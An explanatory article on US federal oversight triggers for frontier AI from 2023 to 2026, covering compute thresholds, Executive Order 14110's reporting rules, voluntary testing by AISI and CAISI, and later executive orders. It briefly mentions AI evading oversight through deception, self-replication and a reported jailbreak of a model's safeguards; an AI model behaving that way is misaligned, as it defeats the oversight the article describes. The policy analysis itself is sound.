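# The US federal government's stance on frontier AI oversight triggers, 2023 to 2025

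## What an oversight trigger is, and where federal policy stood in mid-2023

An oversight trigger is a condition that, once met, obliges or allows a government to require reports, testing or approval. In AI policy the term applies mostly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models that perform at or near the best level of their time. The US federal government had no such trigger in mid-2023. It adopted one by executive order in October 2023 and dropped it in January 2025. Through the rest of 2025 it relied mainly on voluntary testing, while members of Congress proposed their own triggers.

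Other fields have used triggers for decades. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as "systemically important" and comes under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. A business with ten or fewer employees is exempt from some of the paperwork on workplace injuries. Both examples appear in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics wrote for the state's governor. They define a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny.

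### What a trigger measures, what it sets off and what compels it

To describe any of the federal instruments, it is enough to say what its trigger measures, what the trigger sets off, and what compels a company to comply.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do in tests. A trigger can also be an event, such as a public release or a serious accident. The choice of trigger affects when a duty can apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but has test results only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. User numbers therefore cannot trigger a duty that applies during training, such as guarding the model against theft.

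The lightest consequence is a report to an agency. A heavier one is a test, run by the developer or the government. The heaviest is licensing, which bars companies from releasing a model without government permission.

The company's obligation may come from its own promise alone, from an executive order, or from a new statute that Congress writes for AI. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot create new duties for private firms by itself, so it has to rely on a power that Congress has already granted. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense.

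How long a trigger is likely to last depends on its legal basis. A later president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, but repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to override a veto. However, a president can issue an order far faster than Congress can pass a statute, and if the order is revoked, the statute that authorized it stays in force for the next president to use.

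### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that computers perform in training a model. It is easy to confuse with hardware speed, which is the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at that speed for a week.

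For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more, which makes six. If the developer runs through the same data more than once, the total number of operations goes up in proportion.

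Training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 line in Executive Order 14110. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of the hardware's peak speed. At 40%, 100,000 A100 chips would need between 13 and 14 weeks to complete the training.

That example assumes a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Many models use a design called mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of the parameters, and the formula then counts only those active parameters. If the same trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, its training compute would drop to about 10^25, a tenth of the threshold.

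There is also no standard method for deciding which operations to count. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies founded, recommends leaving out versions of a model that the developer trained and then discarded, along with operations repeated only to save memory. Each exclusion lowers the count and so makes those companies' own models less likely to come under oversight, though the reasoning is sensible enough, since discarded work adds nothing to the final model. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run, and leave out later fine-tuning, which they put at around 1% of pre-training compute in most cases, as of 2024. The European Union's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference matters more than the 1% suggests, because by estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made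 after pre-training can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

Regulators like training compute mainly because it is a single number that can be estimated early. The European Commission, in guidelines quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, called it "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate." Companies plan large runs in detail for their own budgets, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before they begin. Heim and Koessler add that a developer cannot easily evade a threshold by training less, since with the same methods less compute yields a weaker model. A firm that rents out chips can also check the total without seeing how the model works. Compute also rises with spending. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices, so a threshold at that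 level spares universities and small firms.

Outsiders without the developer's records estimate training compute much less accurately. Epoch AI considers even its most confident estimates accurate only to within a factor of three. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on secondhand reporting and falls in a category accurate only to within a factor of about 31. An agency therefore needs figures from the developer or the chip provider to determine whether a model is above or below 10^26 operations.

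A compute threshold does not directly measure what a model can do. Heim and Koessler describe a loose relationship between compute and risk, in which more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Better algorithms weaken this relationship further by producing the same ability from less compute. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that capability tests should then decide which precautions a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and would keep compute out of high-stakes decisions. Even the Frontier Model Forum would prefer capability thresholds once the tests are mature. The question of how closely compute tracks capability in practice came up again when Congress took up the subject.

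### Automated AI research and development

Automated AI research and development is the use of AI systems to design, train and improve AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four activities: generating and choosing research ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Automation can range from a researcher asking a model for a few hypotheses to a team of AI agents carrying out all four activities while people check the output.

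*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that covers any use of AI that speeds up progress in the field, including the design of better chips. This definition works well for a conversation among experts, but as a legal trigger it would cover every developer whose engineers find a coding assistant useful. A workable rule would have to specify how much automation triggers it and how to measure that.

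The AI company Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems and years of progress arrive within months. They also list what could slow such a loop, including diminishing returns to research and a shortage of computing power for experiments. Participants in Toner's workshop disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off, but they broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now.

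A trigger tied to public release can miss internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define as making a system available for use only within the organization that developed it. They trace the gap to product regulation, in which duties begin when something goes on the market. Unlike a car, a frontier model can be useful to its maker before anyone buys it. It can be used to develop its successor as soon as it is good enough, often with fewer safeguards than the public version and with permission to change code or launch training runs. Nobody outside the company sees this, because there are no customers to complain and no product for journalists to try. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already made the same point, with the automation of AI research as a leading example.

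Anthropic put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview into wide internal use on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. In April it published a long safety report and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, but did not put it on general sale. A rule triggered by general release would not have applied during those weeks, even though the company was already using the model. Anthropic did check the model against its own capability threshold, which was whether AI was compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that the model fell short, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model."

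A compute threshold avoids this gap because the count is the same whether the company sells the model or keeps it. But it counts the computing power used to train the model, and automated research happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a comparison of existing compute thresholds, lists none that attaches a duty to the computing power used for inference, which means running a finished model. A company could use most of its chips for AI-run research and report nothing new until its next big training run.

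A law can cover internal use. California's SB 53, a state law from September 2025, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries. But Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that the law does not specify what information about those deployments developers must disclose.

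### Federal policy in mid-2023

In the summer of 2023, several federal bodies had relevant powers or expertise, but none had a mandate to oversee frontier models. Two were in the Department of Commerce. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys industry, so it had experience requiring companies to provide information. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards but cannot penalize companies that ignore them. The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and knowledge of nuclear weapons, so it could test models for dangers that depend on classified information. Congress had passed no statute requiring developers of frontier models to report or test anything.

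What guidance there was came from NIST, which had released an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It was voluntary, as the EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) recalled when the next voluntary measure arrived that July. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group.)

That measure was a set of eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the White House announced on July 21, 2023. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described them as non-binding. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.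 This is a loose capability threshold, because the text gives no test or number for "more powerful" and so left each company to judge its own models.

The companies promised red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), later defined red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The companies promised that their testing would give significant attention to bias and other harms to society, and to whether a model could help someone make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, control physical equipment, or copy itself. The list did not include automated AI research, and the closest item was self-replication.

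The companies' promises to test models thoroughly and to publish a report on each model's abilities, limits and safety tests applied to "all major public releases of new models within scope." Neither promise covered a model that a company kept for its own researchers. One commitment did cover unreleased models. The companies promised to protect the weights, the files of parameters that make up a trained model, from theft and from insiders. This was meant to prevent leaks, but it did not require companies to tell the government what a model could do or how they were using it.

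Nothing enforced these commitments. The companies agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with governments, but they did not have to report to any agency or get anyone's approval to release a model. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House text calls the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says the companies meant them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

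## Reporting thresholds under President Biden, October 2023 to January 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, three months after the companies announced their voluntary commitments. The order gave the federal government its first oversight trigger for frontier models. Companies that trained very large models or owned very large computing clusters had to report to the Department of Commerce, but they did not need permission to train or release a model.

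### A capability definition with a compute trigger

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models," which section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, defines mainly by what a model can do. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, is useful in a wide range of contexts, and has learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels). It also performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so. The order gives three examples:

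- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards that keep users away from these abilities.

Automated AI research is not among the examples. The third example, which concerns deception, does not cover it, because a model could be an excellent AI researcher without deceiving anyone. The list is open-ended, so the Commerce Department could have argued that a model able to do AI research also poses a serious risk to security, but it would have had to make that case itself.

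The capability definition alone could not have covered models still in planning. Section 4.2(b) instructed the secretary of commerce to set technical conditions for reporting, and supplied interim ones based on computing power:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for training AI

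In practice, these thresholds replaced the capability definition. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it had shown a dangerous ability, and missed dangerous models just below that line. The biological threshold, a thousand times lower, fit the definition poorly, because a model trained only on protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

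The cluster threshold and the main model threshold are closely related. A cluster that ran at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At a more realistic 40% of peak speed, a cluster at the threshold would take about 29 days to train a reportable model. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 of the A100 chips described earlier. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would fall below the threshold, at about 3 × 10^19 operations per second, although they could train a reportable model in a little over three months. The cluster trigger therefore applied to owners who could train such a model within weeks, even before they began training.

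It was also the only one of the three triggers that did not depend on training a particular model. A company that used a huge cluster to run AI researchers, without training anything new, would still have had to report the cluster. The report would have covered only the cluster's existence, location and total computing power, so the government would not have learned what the company was doing with it.

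### What companies had to report

Developers had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about any current or planned training of a dual-use foundation model, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, how they secured the weights, the results of red-teaming, and what they had done in response to those results.

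NIST was to write guidance for the red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help someone make or use biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to affect real or virtual events, or copy itself or spread. Self-replication was the item closest to automated AI research, as it was in the voluntary commitments, but a model that can copy itself onto another server cannot necessarily design a better model.

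The interim duty was also limited to results of tests "that the company has conducted," so a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results to report. Twenty state attorneys general complained in a February 2024 letter that the order would make companies conduct tests based on federal regulations. The NIST guidance might have led to that, but the order's interim terms did not require companies to conduct tests.

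Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to delay training or block a release, whatever a company reported. If a red team had found that a model could help build a biological weapon, the company would have had to report the finding and any safeguards to the government, but officials would have needed some other legal power to stop the release.

For models that a company kept to itself, the order was stronger than the voluntary commitments. The reporting duties began when a company intended to develop a model, and they applied even if only its own researchers would use it. The company had to report on training, security and test results, but not on how much of its research the finished model was doing.

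In a separate part of the order, Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could aid malicious cyber activity. The interim test again used 10^26 operations, and it also required training on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. For this part Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.

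### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, its export-control bureau, BIS, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models.

BIS then proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it had any reportable training run or cluster, or planned one within the next six months. BIS would reply with questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct any answers BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer follow-up questions. A company that stopped doing reportable work would keep confirming this for seven quarters.

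The proposal kept the 10^26 threshold for general models and left biological models to a separate survey. BIS raised the minimum network speed in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some slower clusters. It also widened the definition by dropping the requirement that the machines sit in one data center, so that a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over several buildings with fast links between them.

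BIS also settled some counting questions that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, in line with industry practice. Peak speed excludes gains from "sparsity," a technique that lets chips skip some of the zeros in a calculation and lets manufacturers advertise higher speeds. "Training" covers any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers help shape its behavior. This broad definition would have mattered more as companies put more computing power into these later stages. However, the proposed regulation is unclear about whether a developer must add the stages together. It refers to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, and a company could try to treat each stage as a separate run.

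BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds when it published the proposal, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It observed that the 10^26 threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use," and estimated the total burden for all new respondents at 5,000 hours a year. BIS expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, although it could limit the growth by updating them.

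Some supporters wanted faster or wider reporting. *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asked for extra reports when something significant and unexpected happened between quarterly reports. This would address a gap, because a company can plan a training run six months ahead but can't predict when it will discover that a model has a dangerous ability. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. This could have revealed information that quarterly reports would miss, including how a company was using a model internally.

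BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The proposal was still at the "Final Rule Stage" in the bureau's spring 2025 agenda, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) reproduced that September. BIS appears not to have finalized or formally withdrawn it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect these reports, but BIS had also based the proposal on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to Commerce.

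### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Presidents have typically used it to make manufacturers fill government orders first, and sometimes to pay for more production capacity. Critics of Executive Order 14110 saw little connection between either use and a demand for test results from AI companies.

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, made the most detailed legal case against the order to a House subcommittee in March 2024. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the Defense Production Act exists to spur production, whereas new duties for models above a certain size would discourage it. He added that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was then considering dozens of AI bills. He also called the Act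 an emergency power and saw no emergency, especially as the "ongoing" duties had no end date. The order does not specify which provision of the Act it relies on. Chilson thought section 705, on gathering information, was the most likely, but objected that agencies mostly use it to find out where the country needs more production capacity.

Other speakers at the hearing took the same view (transcript: House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head." The subcommittee's chair, Nancy Mace, also raised a practical concern, which she credited to John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, that a government record of who held the most advanced models and clusters could give foreign hackers a list of targets. The senior Democrat,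 Gerald Connolly, defended the order's general approach in his opening statement but did not address the legal question.

BIS set out its legal reasoning in the proposed rule six months later. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," inspect records and take sworn testimony, and it expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. BIS noted that makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and argued that they would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know, in BIS's view, which companies were building such models, how reliable the models were and how well they could withstand attack. BIS also wanted to ask about dangerous abilities because adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, and the defense industry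 would have to prepare for that.

BIS had the better argument on the one-time survey. It surveys industries routinely under section 705, and the powers it quoted from that section do not depend on an emergency. The permanent system is harder to defend as an industry study, because it would have required regular safety reports from companies that might never sell anything to the military. BIS did not help its case when it announced the proposal and called the information vital for ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability," which sounds more like the job of a product regulator. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

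BIS had only a partial answer to Mace's worry about hackers. The Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. That ban does not prevent theft, and in September 2024 BIS was still asking the public how it should store the data.

### The AI Safety Institute and voluntary testing

The reports under Executive Order 14110 would have relied on tests that companies ran themselves. The government's own testing began separately and was voluntary. On November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, the administration announced a US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST. Like NIST, AISI could develop tests and publish guidance, but it could not compel a company to hand over a model.

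In August 2024, AISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. AISI and its British counterpart then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. Some of the development tasks required the model to improve another machine-learning model, so AISI was measuring a small part of automated AI research. No compute or capability threshold triggered the tests, and a poor result would not have stopped either release.

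On October 24, 2024, Biden gave AISI more detailed instructions in a National Security Memorandum. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Executive Order 14110 had required such a memorandum. The text, available as *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, made AISI the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary testing. The Department of Energy was to lead on nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency was to develop classified tests for cyberattacks.

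The memorandum also brought automated AI development into federal policy. It gave AISI 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, "subject to private sector cooperation." The tests were to assess whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior," or "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities."

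In the last item, "such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities listed before it, so the clause covers AI that builds dangerous AI, not every acceleration of AI research. The difference may be small for general-purpose models, because a system that can build a more capable successor would probably also make it better at hacking. But a company whose models only sped up its engineers would have had good grounds for saying that the clause did not apply.

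The clause was not an oversight trigger either, because it set no level of automation at which anyone had to act. It specified what AISI should look for in models that developers chose to submit. AISI was to share its findings and any suggested safeguards with the developer and the president's national security adviser. The tests also came before public release, but by then a company might have been using the model internally for weeks.

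The 180 days ran until April 22, 2025, three months into the next presidency. The memorandum remained in place after the revocation of Executive Order 14110. In June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 document and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) gave the administration's reasons, including that the old memorandum had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military too dependent on single vendors.

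The public text of the new memorandum has no clause like the one on automated development. It calls for testing the AI that national security agencies themselves use, and for joint red-teaming with willing companies to help protect the companies' technology. It also provides for a classified annex, which might contain further provisions.

### The export rule on model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, with limits that varied by country. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models trained above a compute threshold, a heavier consequence than a reporting requirement. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes the restriction on model weights as the first control of its kind.

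The rule covered the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more, the same number used in Executive Order 14110 and later in a 2025 Senate bill. It exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS made the threshold adjustable so it could rise as freely available models improved.

A company would have needed a license to export covered weights to many countries. This was the only Biden-era trigger that required government permission, but it applied to moving the weights across a border. A company could still train the same model in the United States, release it there and use it to automate its own research without a license.

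Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that shortly before that date, Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. Commerce announced the decision in a press release and said it planned to repeal the rule.

The press release did not repeal the regulation, however. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule therefore remained legally in effect, though nobody was enforcing it. BIS had planned a formal repeal by the end of September 2026, according to another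 law firm, Miller & Chevalier. A final rule on exports of advanced AI chips was still pending in the Commerce agenda that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized that summer.

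## Revocation and voluntary testing under President Trump, from January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, ending its reporting thresholds for frontier models. For more than a year after that, the federal government tested American frontier models only by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, Trump signed an order with a new trigger, a classified measure of hacking ability. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market.

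### Two executive orders in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148, though accounts often name the wrong order. The full text is in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It cancels 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda, listing Executive Order 14110 59th, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump criticized diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism," but gave no reason related to AI.

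Executive Order 14148 had already revoked Executive Order 14110 when Trump issued Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. The later order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110." Confusion about which order revoked it probably comes from a White House fact sheet released the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), which credits the January 23 order. Trump settled the matter that March in a letter to the Speaker of the House, which identifies Executive Order 14148 as the revoking order.

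In his January 23 order, Trump told three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." If an agency could not do so immediately, it had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed. The same advisers had 180 days to write an action plan.

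Neither order removed the legal basis for the old reporting rules. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and Trump confirmed in a March letter that the 2015 national emergency underlying the planned cloud reporting was still in effect.

The fact sheet calls Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and accuses him of "imposing government control over AI development and deployment." This overstates what the reporting rules did. Commerce could not stop a company from training or releasing a model, and BIS had estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Six months later, the White House made a better argument in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which objects that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." An agency that collects safety test results every quarter could later demand better results. The plan also quotes Vice President Vance's warning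 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents," but the old thresholds applied to the largest developers, not small ones.

### From AISI to CAISI

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) continued to operate after the revocation. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" that earlier officials had justified "under the guise of national security."

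CAISI kept much of AISI's work. It remained part of NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models for national security risks. Like AISI, it had no power to demand access to a model or block a release.

Lutnick narrowed CAISI's focus to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The statement does not mention automated AI research, although AISI had given models AI development tasks in 2024. The words "such as" leave CAISI free to continue those tests, but an office told to look for demonstrable risks has little reason to prioritize a danger that would come mostly from future models.

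Lutnick also gave CAISI, which tests American models for danger, work that had more to do with international competition. He told it to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries, including possible backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control a system), and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reporting that they performed worse than leading American models and were easier to misuse. CAISI could test them without DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the weights, but it needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased American model. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, many other leading developers joined Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 in providing models for testing before release. The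 public learns less about those tests, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published the action plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy with editors' notes, classifies the plan as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Almost all of the plan's recommendations are instructions to federal agencies.

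The plan nonetheless warns that the most powerful AI systems may pose "novel national security risks in the near ..." including risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also argues that because American models are ahead of foreign ones, testing them shows what dangerous capabilities adversaries will soon have. CAISI was to lead these evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers."

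The plan sets no trigger, such as an amount of computing power, a test result or an event, that would oblige a developer to submit a model, and a developer that declined would face no penalty. It leaves the decision on whether to release a model's weights openly "fundamentally up to the developer."

The same White House plan would require research institutions with federal funding to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the genetic sequences and the customers. It calls for ways to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation." The government would require a check when someone tries to physically produce a dangerous biological design, but not when a company builds a model that could help with the design.

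The plan's passage on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and control comes closest to addressing concerns about AI that escapes human direction. It says developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output," which makes a system's behavior hard to predict. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, lead a research program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It also proposes a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses. The stated aim is to make AI dependable enough for defense and other work "where lives are at stake." Such research could help a company supervise AI researchers, but the plan does not require any company to use the results.

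The plan does not mention AI that automates AI research. Its section on AI-enabled science describes models that form hypotheses and design experiments as a welcome development, and recommends automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry, biology and materials science. Another section, on the science of AI, calls for more investment in discoveries that would make AI more capable. Automated AI research would combine these two subjects, and both sections favor faster progress. The introduction includes a commitment to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks," which could cover a sudden acceleration inside a company, but no recommendation directs an agency to watch for one.

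### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

The administration returned to oversight triggers because of concern about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional cybersecurity abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, traces the next executive order to that announcement.

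Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials. The threshold is based on capability rather than compute, so a small model that is very good at hacking could qualify.

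Developers may never learn where the threshold is. In Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the law firm advised companies to ask the government whether their models qualify. Officials were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

- ask whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
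- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- help choose the partners who receive the model early

As Latham & Watkins point out, the 30 days come before the release to selected partners, earlier than a review just before public release would. The 30 days could still begin long after the company's own researchers started using the model.

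Trump added a disclaimer in section 3(c) that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The Congressional Research Service noted that, under the voluntary design, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, because a mandatory system would also need a government test for when a model has become dangerous. Congress could later impose a duty based on the same test. However, it would be hard to hold companies to a standard they cannot see, and the Center for American Progress reports that the administration finalized the framework in early August but declined to publish it.

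### The June 2026 restrictions

On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version open to the public. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer.

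The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It also noted that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, and the government did not publish its evidence.

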